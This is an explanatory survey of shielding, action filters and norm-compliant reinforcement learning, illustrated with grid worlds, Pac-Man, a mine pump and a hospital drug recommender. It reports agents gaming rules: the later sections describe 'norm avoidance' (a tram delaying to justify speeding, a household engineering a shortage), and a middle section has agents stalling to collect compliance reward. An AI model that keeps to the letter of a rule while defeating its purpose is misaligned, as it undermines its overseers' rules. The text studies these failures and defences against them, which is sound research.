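The supervisor checks one action at a time, whereas a *shield* also accounts for where an action may lead. In *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025) trace the idea to an arrangement in which a dependable controller supervises an unreliable one. Bloem and colleagues showed in 2015 how to compute such a safeguard from a logical specification. In 2018, Alshiekh and colleagues combined it with reinforcement learning, treating safety as a game between the agent and its environment. The shield keeps the agent in states from which it can stay safe whatever the environment does.

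Computing a shield requires a safety rule and a model of how actions change the state. Suppose a delivery robot works in a hospital corridor of five cells, with a staircase in cell 5. The robot can move left, move right or stay. Cell 4 is a slippery ramp, and a robot that enters it slides into cell 5 whatever it does next. The safety rule is that the robot must never enter cell 5.

The computation first marks cell 5 as unsafe. It then marks every cell where no action reliably avoids a marked cell, and repeats this until it finds no more. The first pass marks cell 4. Cell 3 stays unmarked because the robot can still stay there or turn back. The shield then allows only actions that keep the robot in unmarked cells:

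| Robot's position | Left | Stay | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 1 | wall | allowed | allowed |
| Cell 2 | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| Cell 3 | allowed | allowed | blocked |

A supervisor that checked only one action ahead would let the robot move right from cell 3, because standing in cell 4 breaks no rule, but by the next check it would be too late to prevent the fall.

The same trap can occur on a hospital ward. Suppose one rule forbids giving drugs A and B within 48 hours of each other, and another requires drug B if the patient gets worse. A one-step check allows drug A on Monday. If the patient gets worse on Tuesday, both giving drug B and withholding it break a rule.

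Real environments are rarely as predictable as the corridor. If the robot slid only one time in ten, a strict shield would still close cell 4 for good. *Probabilistic* shields accept a limited risk instead. The version in Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, allows action a in state s if

P(s, a) ≥ 1 − θ

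where P(s, a) is the probability of staying safe for the next h steps if the agent takes action a and then acts as safely as possible, and θ is the risk that people are willing to accept. For a robot that moves right from cell 3 and then turns back, P is 0.9. The shield blocks the move if θ is 0.05 and allows it if θ is 0.2. If h is 1, P is 1 and the shield allows the move whatever the value of θ, because the danger lies one step further on.

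This test does not count risks the agent has already taken. With θ at 0.2, the shield would let the robot visit cell 4 repeatedly, and after ten visits the chance that it had fallen at least once would be about 65 per cent. A hospital that wanted to limit the total risk over a month would have to track it separately.

How far the shield looks ahead can matter more than the exact value of θ. In one of Brorholt and colleagues' test environments, the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding road where the danger comes later, then follows its choice for 100 steps. With a lookahead of 75 steps or fewer, the final policy ended in an unsafe state in 40.1 per cent of episodes. With a lookahead of 100 steps or more, it never ended in one, but it earned about half as much reward.

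### Before or after the agent's choice

A shield can hide unsafe actions before the agent chooses, or override an unsafe choice afterwards. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a tool that takes the first approach. It generates a model from the program of a small grid game, so the user doesn't have to write or read the model. It then calculates the risk of every action in every state and gives the agent a list of permitted actions at each step. The model couldn't be generated this way for a setting such as a hospital ward, where no program contains the transition rules.

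Georgescu and colleagues' shield acts after the agent proposes an action. If the action is forbidden, the shield replaces it with a permitted one, either at random or according to the agent's own ranking. This kind of override can also work with an agent that nobody can modify, such as a commercial drug recommender. But if the recommender returns one drug and no ranking, the shield has no good basis for choosing a substitute, so blocking the order or asking a doctor would be safer.

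Overriding also complicates later training. Suppose the recommender proposes the reserved antibiotic, the shield substitutes the first-line drug, and the patient recovers. If the training data pairs the proposal with the outcome, the system learns that the reserved antibiotic worked. The hospital must therefore record which drug the patient received.

### When the shield's model is wrong

A shield's guarantee holds only while its model of the environment is correct. Much of the recent work is on relaxing this condition.

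Brorholt and colleagues assume that people know which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. Their shield starts out cautious. As the agent acts, the system counts the transitions that occur, estimates a range for each probability, and recomputes the shield every 1,000 episodes. If the estimated risk of an action lies between 10 and 30 per cent and the limit is 20, a *robust* shield uses the upper estimate and blocks the action, while an *optimistic* shield uses the lower one and allows it. When no action meets the limit, the shield allows the safest action and any that are nearly as safe.

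In the hardest of the five environments, the agent earns reward by visiting checkpoints near a gravity well without crashing into it. Without a shield, the final policy was unsafe in 99.2 per cent of episodes. With the adaptive shield, it was unsafe in about 4 per cent, close to the 4.5 per cent for a shield computed from the true probabilities. But the adaptive version earned less than half as much reward (8.3 against 19.9), because it also blocked actions it had not yet learned were safe.

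Finding out which actions are safe requires trying them. Brorholt and colleagues let the agent take a random action 5 per cent of the time, including actions that the shield would block. That is acceptable in a simulation, but a hospital can't give patients forbidden drugs to improve its estimates. Too much caution can also make an agent less safe. In a simulation of aircraft avoiding a collision, the robust shields kept the agent on a mediocre route that it knew instead of a safer one that it had not explored, so they did not produce the safest policies.

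Georgescu and colleagues deal with a different fault, a false assumption in the logic itself. In one of their examples, a mine pump must run when the water is high and stay off when there is methane, which could explode. The specification assumes that high water and methane never occur together. When they do, the two requirements conflict and the original shield has no defined behaviour. A separate checker detects the false assumption, and a program that learns logical rules weakens it. If no strategy can then satisfy every requirement, the program weakens a requirement too. In this case, it changes the first one to "run the pump when the water is high and there is no methane".

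The agent with this adaptive shield met the repaired requirements in every test, in both the original and the changed mine. An agent whose fixed shield enforced both original requirements succeeded in every test in the original mine but failed in every test in the changed one. A fixed control program built from the repaired specification also complied, but its average reward was much lower (−1,018 against −765) because it could not learn at what times pumping was cheap.

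The repair is readable, so an engineer can see what changed. But the program also ranked avoiding an explosion above preventing a flood without human approval. Most people would agree with that ranking, but they might not agree if a hospital's software weakened the rule on reserved antibiotics because the first-line drug was out of stock. A protocol committee could let a program correct assumptions about the ward without approval, but the committee should approve any change to what the protocol requires.

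### Policy fixes

*ASP-Driven Emergency Planning for Norm Violations in Reinforcement Learning* (Adam and Eiter, 2025) presents a method called a *policy fix*, which looks several steps ahead without computing a shield for every state in advance. It starts when an agent breaks a norm that its training did not include. The method then searches for a new policy with the smallest total penalty for future violations, assuming that the environment behaves as badly as possible. If several policies have the same total penalty, it picks the one closest to the agent's learned preferences. Another version weighs the penalties against the expected reward, so that an agent with no fully compliant option can still act.

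Finding the best policy for the whole future would take too long, so the program plans only the next k steps and usually replans after each step. It uses answer set programming to generate possible sequences of actions and check them against every move the environment could make. Adam and Eiter point out that the normative supervisor is in effect this method with k = 1.

They tested the method on a game in which an agent crosses a large grid and should avoid trampling plants and frogs. The frogs move unpredictably. These are the results for a grid with 250 of each:

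| Steps planned ahead | Plants killed | Frogs killed | Average time per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| No policy fix | 4.0 | 2.8 | 0.05 seconds |
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.3 seconds |
| 4 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.5 seconds |
| 6 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.4 seconds |

In these runs the program considered only the cells within three steps of the agent. Widening this to five steps raised the time to compute a six-step plan to 6.5 seconds without improving the result. Most of the benefit came from the first four steps of the plan. For a treatment recommender, a delay of several seconds would rarely matter.

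In Pac-Man, planning further ahead mainly raised the agent's win rate. On the largest maze, with four ghosts, the original agent ate 2.28 ghosts per game and won 81 per cent of the time. Checking one step ahead cut the number eaten to 0.09 but lowered the win rate to 78 per cent. When it checked six steps ahead, the agent ate 0.03 ghosts per game and won 88 per cent of the time, more than it had without the rule.

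Adam and Eiter also tried a task closer to ordinary work, deciding which data a network router should store. One norm required the router to delete news items after 10 time steps, and another required it to keep government content for at least 20. Across five simulated scenarios, policy fixes reduced breaches of the first norm from 5,290 to 370 and of the second from 287 to 88, while the router answered almost as many requests from its store as before (24, down from 25). All 88 breaches of the second norm came from one scenario, where more protected content arrived than the store could hold.

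A policy fix, like a shield, needs a model of what actions lead to. No exact model exists for the course of an illness, but many ward rules don't need one. For example, whether an order for the reserved antibiotic breaks the protocol depends on the patient's record, not on how the patient will respond. For sequences such as drug A followed by drug B, a program could use the protocol's time limits and treat the patient's condition as unpredictable.

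### Language-model agents

An agent playing Pac-Man has only five actions, but a language-model agent can write any command, message or database query. A filter cannot list all of these and pick the next best, so it usually has to block the action, tell the agent to try again or ask a person.

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) is a small language for writing such filters. Each rule names a trigger, a condition to check and a response. For example, an order for the reserved antibiotic might trigger a check of whether the record shows that a first drug failed, and if it doesn't, the system asks a doctor. A rule can also stop the agent, substitute an action specified in the rule, or have the language model re-examine its plan. In tests, such rules prevented more than 90 per cent of unsafe actions by agents that run code and all hazardous actions by simulated robots, with delays measured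 in milliseconds. Rules written by a language model did less well. In the robot tasks, about 96 per cent of the actions they flagged were hazardous, but they caught only 71 per cent of the hazards.

*ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) uses a language model to extract checkable rules from written policy documents and group them by the type of action they govern. When an agent proposes an action, the system retrieves the relevant rules, gathers evidence and estimates whether the action complies. It caught about 90 per cent of violations and took less than half as long as earlier methods. This approach would spare a hospital much of the work of writing rules, but an error in extracting a rule would affect every order the rule covers.

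The newer ContrAgent and Sentinel, which also check actions before they take effect, rely less on a language model's judgement.

When breaches are rare, a filter with a high detection rate can still block more legitimate orders than rule-breaking ones. Suppose a hospital's filter catches 90 per cent of breaches and wrongly blocks 2 per cent of legitimate orders. If one order in a hundred breaks a rule, then out of 10,000 orders the filter will correctly block 90 and wrongly block 198. This is a reason to ask a doctor about doubtful orders instead of blocking them outright.

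### Changing the rules without retraining

An external filter shares the monitor's main advantage, which is that an amended protocol applies from the next order without retraining. Building a rule into the agent takes much longer. For each set of rules in their Pac-Man study, Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler ran 100 trials to find suitable penalties and trained five policies in each trial. Training one policy for 20 million steps, the most they used, took about five hours on a single processor core.

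But an agent may need to adapt when the filter changes. Brorholt and colleagues observed that reward dropped in several environments after the filter's first update and recovered only as the agent adapted. An agent that has stopped learning cannot adapt and may keep proposing a forbidden action, as the Pac-Man agent did when it stood still and waited to be eaten. It also remains unsafe without the filter, so its old behaviour would return immediately if a software fault disabled the filter or someone hurriedly switched it off.

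Agents that learn the rules can avoid some of these problems. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler compared their trained agents with agents that used policy fixes on a smaller maze. Under the vegan rule, agents with policy fixes committed 0.19 violations per game, and the trained agents committed fewer than 0.01. When only one of the two ghosts was off limits, both kinds of agent committed nearly the same number of violations, but the trained agents won 88 to 90 per cent of their games and those with policy fixes won 74 per cent. The trained agents had far more practice. Their method needs no model of the environment.

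However, training can fail when conditions change. Georgescu and colleagues also tested two methods that train an agent to respect safety limits. Both agents met the requirements in the original mine, but in the changed mine they did so only about 1 per cent of the time.

Adam and Eiter present policy fixes as a temporary measure until the agent has learned the new norms. A hospital that amends its protocol could likewise use the filter to enforce the new rule while the developers retrain the recommender. It should keep the filter after retraining, because a system that continues to learn can also unlearn the rule.

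## Building the rules into what the agent learns

A filter doesn't change an agent's preferences, so the filtered Pac-Man agent still ranked forbidden moves highest. If breaches count against an agent during training, it can plan around a rule from the start. Neufeld gives the example of a self-driving car whose route crosses private land it may not enter. With a filter, the car drives to the boundary and has to turn back, whereas a car that has learned the rule picks another road before setting out.

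### Keeping a separate count of violations

Neufeld's 2022 method, *norm-guided reinforcement learning*, uses the same prover as the normative supervisor but lets the agent act freely during training. For each action the agent takes, the prover checks whether the norms forbid it in that state. The agent receives −1 on a second reward signal if they do, and 0 otherwise. The agent learns one Q-function (a full set of Q-values) for each signal. The second Q-function estimates, as a negative number, how many violations an action will lead to.

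When choosing an action, the agent first checks each action's estimated violations. Every action whose estimate meets a threshold set by people passes. If none does, only the action with the best estimate passes. The agent then takes the passing action with the highest expected reward.

Suppose a recommender that works this way has four options for a patient. As in the earlier example, the protocol forbids giving drugs A and B within 48 hours of each other and requires drug B if the patient gets worse. The figures are invented:

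| Option | Expected reward | Expected violations |
|---|---|---|
| Reserved antibiotic | 9 | −1 |
| Drug A | 8 | −0.3 |
| Drug C | 7 | 0 |
| No drug yet | 4 | 0 |

Giving the reserved antibiotic breaks a rule immediately. Giving drug A breaks none today, but there is a 30 per cent chance that the patient will get worse within 48 hours, and then any choice will break a rule. With a threshold of zero, only drug C and waiting pass, and the recommender picks drug C. A filter that checks one action at a time would remove only the reserved antibiotic, leaving drug A as the best option. With a threshold of −0.5, drug A passes too, and the recommender picks it.

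Neufeld proves that the size of the penalty does not affect which policies break the fewest rules. Doubling the penalty doubles every figure in the violations column and leaves their order unchanged. But whether a policy passes a threshold other than zero does depend on the penalty's size. At double the penalty, drug A's figure is −0.6, so it no longer meets a threshold of −0.5. In a second version of the method, the agent multiplies expected violations by a weight and adds the result to the expected reward. With a weight of 2, the agent chooses drug A, and with a weight of 5 it chooses drug C, so someone still has to find a suitable weight.

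### Learning and filtering compared

Neufeld first tested both versions in a tiny Pac-Man maze, five squares by three, with one ghost. The ban on eating it followed from three norms: Pac-Man must be benevolent, eating a person counts as not being benevolent, and eating the blue ghost counts as eating a person. Both versions learned the same policy. These are the results over 1,000 games:

| Agent | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
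|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 68.5% | 442 | 0.851 |
| Ordinary, with the supervisor as a filter | 46.6% | 25 | 0 |
| Norm-guided | 82.0% | 434 | 0.142 |
| Norm-guided, with the filter | 86.3% | 448 | 0.001 |

The filter alone stopped the breaches but made the agent play badly. Norm-guided learning alone hardly affected the score, but the agent still ate a sixth as many ghosts as before. Combining the two gave the best results on every measure except the number of ghosts eaten, which was one more in 1,000 games than with the filter alone.

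In a larger maze with two ghosts, a table of every state would have been too big, so the agent estimated its Q-values from a few features of the game. The weighted version ate 0.03 ghosts per game, compared with 1.67 for an ordinary agent. With a threshold of zero, Pac-Man stayed at its starting point, where it could not break the rule.

The choice of features caused another failure. When Neufeld gave Pac-Man permission to eat the blue ghost, the agent still avoided both ghosts because the feature that counted nearby ghosts ignored their colour. Once each ghost had its own feature, the agent ate 0.81 blue ghosts and 0.02 orange ones per game. Similarly, a treatment recommender whose input did not include earlier treatment could learn the ban on the reserved antibiotic but not the exception to it.

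Norm-guided learning is also poor at teaching an agent to choose the lesser violation when it can't avoid breaking a rule. The prover only checks whether an action is forbidden, so the agent loses the same point for putting up a white fence as for a red one, even though the red one breaks more rules. Neufeld (2024), in *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving*, therefore counts how many violations each action involves. The paper also replaces the prover with a function computed in advance, which makes training much faster because the prover no longer runs at every step.

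### Rewards for compliance and the procrastinating merchant

The prover checks one moment at a time, so it cannot handle deadlines on its own. A *restraining bolt*, named after the device that keeps droids obedient in Star Wars, uses temporal formulas instead. *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2019) introduced the original version, in which the agent receives a reward for satisfying each formula. The agent and the formulas can rely on different information. For example, a recommender might learn from laboratory values while a formula refers to whether a nurse knows about an alert. Each formula becomes an automaton, and the agent learns from its own state and the current state of every automaton, so it can learn to behave differently while a duty is outstanding.

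This design handles conditional rules badly. An agent satisfies "If you are at a tree, do not take wood" at every step it spends away from a tree. It earns the reward for each of those steps, so it collects more the longer it takes to finish its task. Neufeld and colleagues saw agents get stuck in cycles for this reason.

In their worked example, a merchant can take ore from a rock and wood from a tree, then sell both at a market. The merchant earns 50 points for taking each item and 100 for selling it. The rule forbids taking wood. The merchant starts among bandits and can either fight free at once or keep trying to slip away. Slipping away never succeeds, and after 15 attempts the run ends with a loss of 50 points. Each step of delay reduces a reward's value by 10 per cent.

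For the merchant to leave the wood alone, the reward for each compliant step must be above 103.1 points. For the merchant to leave the bandits, it must be below 60.0. No reward meets both conditions. Putting numbers into the formulas for the three plans gives these totals:

| Plan | No bolt | Reward of 50 per compliant step | Reward of 110 per compliant step | Penalty of 110 per breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
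| Sell ore only | 75 | 401 | **792** | **75** |
| Sell ore and forbidden wood | **143** | **436** | 787 | 71 |
| Stay with the bandits | −10 | 387 | **863** | −10 |

With the smaller reward, breaking the rule is the best plan. The larger reward makes obeying the rule better than stealing, but staying with the bandits is better still because the run lasts 15 steps instead of 10.

The last column shows the remedy that Neufeld and colleagues introduced in 2024, the *normative restraining bolt*. It attaches a penalty to each violation specification, the formula that becomes true when the agent breaks a norm. The agent now earns nothing for steps on which the norm does not apply, so the merchant has no reason to linger. The penalty must still exceed 103.1 points to outweigh the profit from the wood, but it no longer has an upper limit.

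### Exceptions, repeated breaches and lesser duties

To represent a permission, Neufeld and colleagues add a formula whose reward cancels the penalty. In one test on a larger map, the merchant lost 100 points for taking wood but earned them back if it was carrying none at the time, and it took wood exactly once.

They also reset each automaton after a breach so that it can register another. In a test with a contrary-to-duty obligation, the merchant lost 5 points for entering a dangerous area and 120 for failing to hand over its goods when bandits attacked there. The map forced it through one such area, where it handed over the goods as required. It then avoided a second dangerous area, even though the route through that area offered more resources. Without the reset, the merchant would have entered the second area, because it would already have incurred the penalty for entering and could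 not incur it again.

A deadline also worked. With a penalty of 50 points for reaching the market after sunset, the merchant took a shorter, less profitable route.

Neufeld and colleagues found all these penalties by trial and error. That is manageable for two norms on a small map, but each extra norm adds a penalty that may interfere with the others. Changing the norms also means retraining the agent.

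### Ranking the norms

*Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2025) addresses both problems by making each norm a separate objective. It uses multi-objective reinforcement learning (MORL), in which an agent keeps several scores separate instead of adding them up straight away. With this method, people rank the norms and an algorithm works out the penalties (Ciabattoni and Neufeld, *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper*, AIhub, 2025).

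The ranking determines how large each penalty has to be. Suppose a merchant can meet a deadline only by entering a dangerous area, for a penalty of 30 points, and leaving behind goods worth 20. If the deadline ranks higher, the penalty for missing it must be more than 50 points, ignoring the discount for later steps. To set the penalties for the whole map, the algorithm first finds every policy that would be best under some combination of penalties, then uses linear programming to pick a combination that enforces the ranking.

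The researchers prove that when the norms do not conflict, an agent that learns optimal behaviour commits as few violations as possible over time. When the norms conflict, the computed penalties ensure that an optimal agent minimises violations, starting with those of the highest-ranked norm.

In the grid world, they ranked reaching the market by a deadline above staying out of dangerous areas. The merchant broke the lower norm only when it could not otherwise meet the higher one. It crossed one dangerous area because there was no other way to leave the start of the map, but later chose a safe path over a dangerous one with more resources.

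People can also switch individual norms off and on again. A hospital could use this for a restriction that applies only during a drug shortage. But the agent learns a separate Q-function for each norm, so people can't switch on a rule it hasn't learned.

Computing the penalties takes a lot of memory. Neufeld and colleagues report needing up to 256 gigabytes for two norms, even though their grid world was fairly small.

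### When a strict ranking stops all work

In their 2026 paper, Neufeld and colleagues also reject the strict ranking itself. A self-driving car that ranked avoiding collisions strictly above everything else would never leave the garage, because every trip adds some risk of a collision, and no lower norm or passenger's request could outweigh that risk, however small. Pac-Man stood still at a threshold of zero for the same reason. A recommender that ranked avoiding allergic reactions strictly above everything else would never recommend an antibiotic.

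With penalties, the agent therefore no longer earns anything by procrastinating, but it will still wait if every way of doing its task risks a breach and the penalty is large enough.

Neufeld and colleagues replace the strict ranking with a score for whole policies:

ζ = (average game score ÷ highest possible score) + Σ b^rank × (share of possible violations avoided)

The sum runs over the norms, and a higher rank means a more important norm. With b set to 10, a norm of rank 2 has a weight of 100 and one of rank 1 has a weight of 10, so one percentage point of compliance with the higher norm counts as much as ten points with the lower. The larger b is, the closer the score comes to a strict ranking. In a test with two conflicting duties, raising b slightly improved compliance with the higher norm and significantly reduced compliance with the lower one.

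A search program tries different sets of penalties, each penalty between 50 and 5,000 points. It trains agents with each set and keeps the set whose agents score highest. This avoids the memory problem, but it finds only the best of the sets that the program tried.

### Conflicting duties in Pac-Man

Neufeld and colleagues used this method to train neural networks in a maze with two ghosts. The networks received 83 features of the game along with the state of each automaton. One norm forbade eating ghosts. Another, with a higher rank, required Pac-Man to eat a ghost before reaching 100 points. These are the results with PPO, a learning algorithm that adjusts the policy directly instead of estimating Q-values:

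| Norms in training | Ghosts eaten per game | Games in which Pac-Man missed the deadline | Games won | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.64 | 72.7% | 85.2% | 1,498 |
| Eat no ghosts | 0.005 | does not apply | 89.2% | 839 |
| Eat a ghost before 100 points | not reported | 5.6% | 83.2% | 1,441 |
| Both | 1.03 | 3.6% | 81.7% | 909 |
| Both, and stop for a turn after eating a ghost | 1.10 | 3.3% | 90.0% | 1,030 |

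The ban on eating ghosts cut the score by 660 points, less than the 730 or so that the ghosts had been worth. With both norms, an ideal agent would eat exactly one ghost per game. The trained agents came close, eating more than one in 5.6 per cent of games. In the last row, where eating a ghost creates a duty to give up a turn, the agents broke that duty only about three times in 1,000 games.

The researchers also trained agents on images of the game instead of prepared features. Under the simple ban, these agents ate about one ghost in 1,000 games. But training failed when the two norms conflicted, because the penalty for missing the deadline came long after the moves that caused it. The agents also struggled to tell the ghosts apart when only one was off limits, since scared ghosts turn very pale shades of orange and blue. These agents still relied on a labelling function to supply the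 facts to the automata.

### Letting stakeholders argue about the penalty

So far the designers have fixed the exceptions in advance. In π-NoCCHIO, Alcaraz uses arguments from several stakeholders to determine whether an exception holds. The system's stakeholder models come from Jiminy, the component that looks for agreement among stakeholders, and its two Q-functions come from norm-guided learning. Jiminy advises on actions before they are taken, while π-NoCCHIO evaluates the state an action has led to.

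In one example, a self-driving taxi has stopped on a city road beside a nearly empty car park, although a norm forbids stopping on the road. The taxi company's model includes the argument that taxis are normally exempt. The police's model includes the counterargument that there is a parking space nearby. No argument attacks this counterargument, so the norm applies and the taxi receives −1 on its violation signal. If the arguments end in a tie, a ranking of the stakeholders decides the outcome.

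Alcaraz keeps violations apart from rewards because, if rewards have no upper limit, an agent may find one large enough to outweigh any penalty. The taxi therefore first selects the actions with the fewest expected violations, then the most rewarding of these. Alcaraz also offers a less strict version with a tolerance margin, which accepts actions slightly worse than the best. In the table of drugs, a margin of 0.5 would let drug A through, just as the threshold of −0.5 did. The two differ when every option is bad. If the best option had an estimate of −0.6, the threshold would let only that option through, while the margin would accept anything down to −1.1.

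Like the risk limit of a probabilistic shield, the margin applies afresh to each decision, so small tolerated risks can add up.

Alcaraz tested the system on a grid of roads, pavements and walls. The taxi had to collect a passenger and drive to a building without using the pavement, speeding or stopping on the road. It could pick the passenger up on the road, which broke a norm because there was parking nearby, or at the parking space for 5 points less. There were four versions of the task:

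- In the basic version, the trained taxi scored 77 points out of a possible 79 and committed no violations.
- In the second, waiting without a passenger cost nothing. The taxi reached the maximum of 140.5 points without a violation, but it did so by waiting until evening, when a late taxi with a passenger was allowed to speed. Alcaraz calls this *norm avoidance*.
- In the third, the speed limit sometimes applied even when an exception would normally have lifted it, as if a human operator had intervened. The taxi learned to comply.
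- In the fourth, a short cut led over one square of pavement. The strict agent did not take it. An agent with a margin of one violation did, and earned more.

The third version has a switch for each norm, which an operator can use to force the norm on or off or leave it to the stakeholders' arguments. The taxi learns to respond to the setting. Alcaraz warns that an attacker could also use the switches, and suggests leaving them out for the most sensitive norms.

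After training, the designers can remove the stakeholders' models from the taxi and reconnect them later to investigate an accident. Removing them keeps the stakeholders' reasoning private. But an adaptive system would need the models for as long as it kept learning, because they produce its violation signal.

### Improving a policy that already complies

An agent that learns from penalties has to break a rule to learn the penalty for it. Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, instead start from a policy that already complies and look for better ones. They derive obligations from a logic of what an agent ought to bring about, and express what those obligations require as a probability. For example, a robot might be required to have at least an 85 per cent probability of reaching a goal without first entering a hazard.

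The algorithm visits one state at a time. For each action available there, it calculates the probability of meeting the requirement and discards the action if that probability is below the limit. It then switches to the most rewarding of the remaining actions if that raises the policy's value. It stops when a full pass through the states changes nothing. Makarova and Abbas present a proof that the final policy satisfies the constraint and that no change to a single state's action could improve it without breaking the constraint. A better policy that differs in several states may still exist.

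However, the proof has a gap. The requirement concerns the probability from the starting state, but the algorithm applies the same limit to the probability from the state it is visiting. Suppose the limit is a minimum of 40 per cent. From the start, the robot reaches a junction half the time and a dead end otherwise. At the junction, its current action always leads to the goal, so the probability from the start is 50 per cent. A more rewarding action leads to the goal 40 per cent of the time. Switching to that action passes the test at the junction but lowers the probability from the start to 20 per cent. Recalculating the probability from the start before accepting each change would close the gap.

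In their experiments, Makarova and Abbas checked that the final policies met the requirement. On a model with four states, the algorithm found the best permitted policy both times. On a model with six states, it returned a worse one until they let it take random permitted actions. Even with these random actions, it found the best policy in at most 42 of 100 runs under the 85 per cent requirement. Each test took less than a fifth of a second, but the models were tiny, and the method requires every transition probability to be known in advance.

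### Optimal agents and trained agents

The proofs for norm-guided learning and for ranked norms apply only to optimal policies. Training may not produce one, and in some experiments it clearly didn't. In the tiny Pac-Man maze, the norm-guided agent still ate 0.142 ghosts per game after 9,000 training games. Adding the filter reduced this to 0.001. A policy with far fewer violations therefore existed, but the agent had not found it, so the proof that an optimal agent breaks the fewest rules did not apply to this agent.

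The conflict between the two Pac-Man norms is an even better test, because Neufeld and colleagues trained a second set of agents with the same penalties and the same 20 million steps. These used a deep Q-network, which estimates Q-values with a neural network, instead of PPO. The best possible policy was the same for both sets. The PPO agents missed the deadline in 3.6 per cent of games and won 82 per cent, while the deep Q-network agents missed it in 41 per cent and won 18 per cent. Nobody could have predicted this difference from the norms or the penalties, and it appeared only when the researchers tested the agents.

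An optimal policy may also lead to violations far in the future. If each step counts for 10 per cent less than the one before, a violation 20 steps away has 12 per cent of the weight of one now. Alcaraz recommends counting future violations in full when runs have a fixed end, although the taxi experiments used a discount of 1 per cent per step.

When a monitor misreads a note, it gives one wrong verdict. If the same error recurs in the training labels, the agent is penalized for permitted treatments or not penalized for forbidden ones, and the mistake becomes part of its policy. Neufeld and colleagues expect noisy labels to slow training and produce worse policies.

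The proofs do not cover the training period. Alcaraz's taxis chose a random action at least 10 per cent of the time over two million steps, or roughly 200,000 random actions at a minimum. A hospital would have to confine such exploration to a simulation, and a proof of optimality would then hold only for the simulated patients.

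## When an agent learns to make a rule stop applying

Filters block violations and penalties discourage them, but neither applies when an exception permits the action. An agent that can create the conditions for an exception can therefore avoid both. Suppose the hospital's recommender has learned that patients recover slightly faster on the reserved antibiotic. The protocol permits this drug once a first drug has failed to help within 48 hours. The recommender could propose the first drug at the lowest allowed dose, wait two days, and then propose the reserved drug if the patient is no better. Each step complies with the protocol, so a monitor that counts violations would not flag any of them.

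*Norm Avoidance and Reinforcement Learning* (Alcaraz, Neufeld and colleagues, 2025) calls this *norm avoidance*, where the agent keeps to the letter of a rule but works against its purpose. Alcaraz's thesis develops the idea and gives a human example. Dog adoptions rose during the COVID-19 lockdowns, partly because some people wanted a reason to go outside. People who already had a dog, or wanted one anyway, used the same exception for dog walking without avoiding the rule. A record of who walked a dog, and when, would not distinguish the two groups.

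### The late tram and the short household

In one of Alcaraz's cases, a tram must not exceed the speed limit unless it is behind schedule. A tram that leaves a stop on time can reach the next one on time without speeding. But if it waits at the stop, more passengers board and it falls behind schedule, so the limit no longer applies. It can then speed and still arrive on time, with more passengers than if it had left on time.

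Alcaraz separates three signals. Compliance (C) is −1 when the agent does what the norm forbids, whether or not an exception holds. Defeat (D) is −1 when an exception holds. The violation signal combines them:

V = min(0, C − D)

With invented passenger numbers, the tram's options look like this:

| Behaviour | C | D | V | Passengers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves on time and keeps to the limit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
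| Leaves on time and speeds | −1 | 0 | −1 | 20 |
| Waits, then speeds | −1 | −1 | 0 | 26 |

An agent that minimises violations and then maximises reward will wait and speed. Raising the penalty for violations makes no difference, because there is no violation to penalise.

The other case is a smart grid, where an agent manages a household's energy. The agent draws from a shared pool and may buy from the national grid only if it has consumed less than the optimal amount. It deliberately takes a little less than it needs from the pool so that it can legally buy from the national grid, even though the energy it leaves may go to waste. It stores what it buys and profits when energy becomes scarce and prices rise. Unlike the tram, the household can't reach its goal without creating an exception, so it should take its full share from the pool and give up the purchase.

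### When using an exception counts as avoidance

Alcaraz's definition applies when an agent does what a norm would otherwise forbid while an exception holds. There are two possible excuses:

- Something other than the agent caused the exception, and no path to the agent's goal complies with the norm.
- The exception arose while the agent was on a fully compliant path to one of its goals, and no compliant path to that goal would have left the norm in force.

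Neither excuse applies to the tram, because it caused its own delay and could have left on time. They don't apply to the household either, because its shortage served only to permit the purchase.

As worded, the definition requires both excuses, which can't be what Alcaraz intends. In the thesis, Alcaraz approves of a car that drives on the pavement because an obstacle blocks the only road. Only the first excuse applies there. Alcaraz also approves of a household that buys more energy after running short because it shared some with its neighbours. That household caused its own shortage, so only the second excuse applies. These verdicts make sense if either excuse is enough.

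The agent learns another Q-function, Q_D, to decide whether it caused an exception. Q_D estimates whether each action will lead to the norm's defeat, and the agent is responsible if a different action would have made defeat less likely. Suppose leaving on time has a value of −0.1, because traffic may delay the tram anyway, and waiting has a value of −0.9. A tram that waits is responsible for being late. If a signal fault holds the tram at the stop, every action has a value of −1 and the tram is not responsible. The agent stores the result, so speeding several minutes later still counts against it.

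This test ignores how much the values of two actions differ. It counts an agent as responsible for choosing an action with a value of −0.11 when another has −0.10, although the gap between the two learned estimates may be noise. It also counts a tram as responsible if it waits and then meets a signal fault, even if the fault alone would have made it late.

### Three remedies

Each of Alcaraz's remedies gives the agent an ordered list of Q-functions. The agent keeps the actions that do best on the first, picks the best of those on the second, and so on:

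| Remedy | Order of priority | What the agent needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Lex | Q_V, Q_C†, Q_R | Whether it complied with each norm and whether an exception held |
| Lex-C | Q_V, Q_C†, Q_G, Q_C, Q_R | The same, and which states achieve a goal |
| Lex-O | Q_V, Q_C‡, Q_G, Q_C, Q_R | The same as Lex-C, and whether an earlier action that created an exception was a legitimate step towards a goal |

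Q_V covers expected violations, Q_G the goals reached, Q_C all non-compliance and Q_R the ordinary reward. Q_C† counts non-compliance only under exceptions for which the agent is responsible. Q_C† depends on Q_C and Q_D, so the agent has to learn those two before training on Q_C†.

Lex is enough to make the tram leave on time, because waiting and then speeding scores badly on Q_C†. But Lex disregards exceptions with an outside cause. If an obstacle blocks the road, Lex lets a car drive on the pavement even when there is a detour. Lex-C takes the detour because it selects the most compliant way to reach the goal.

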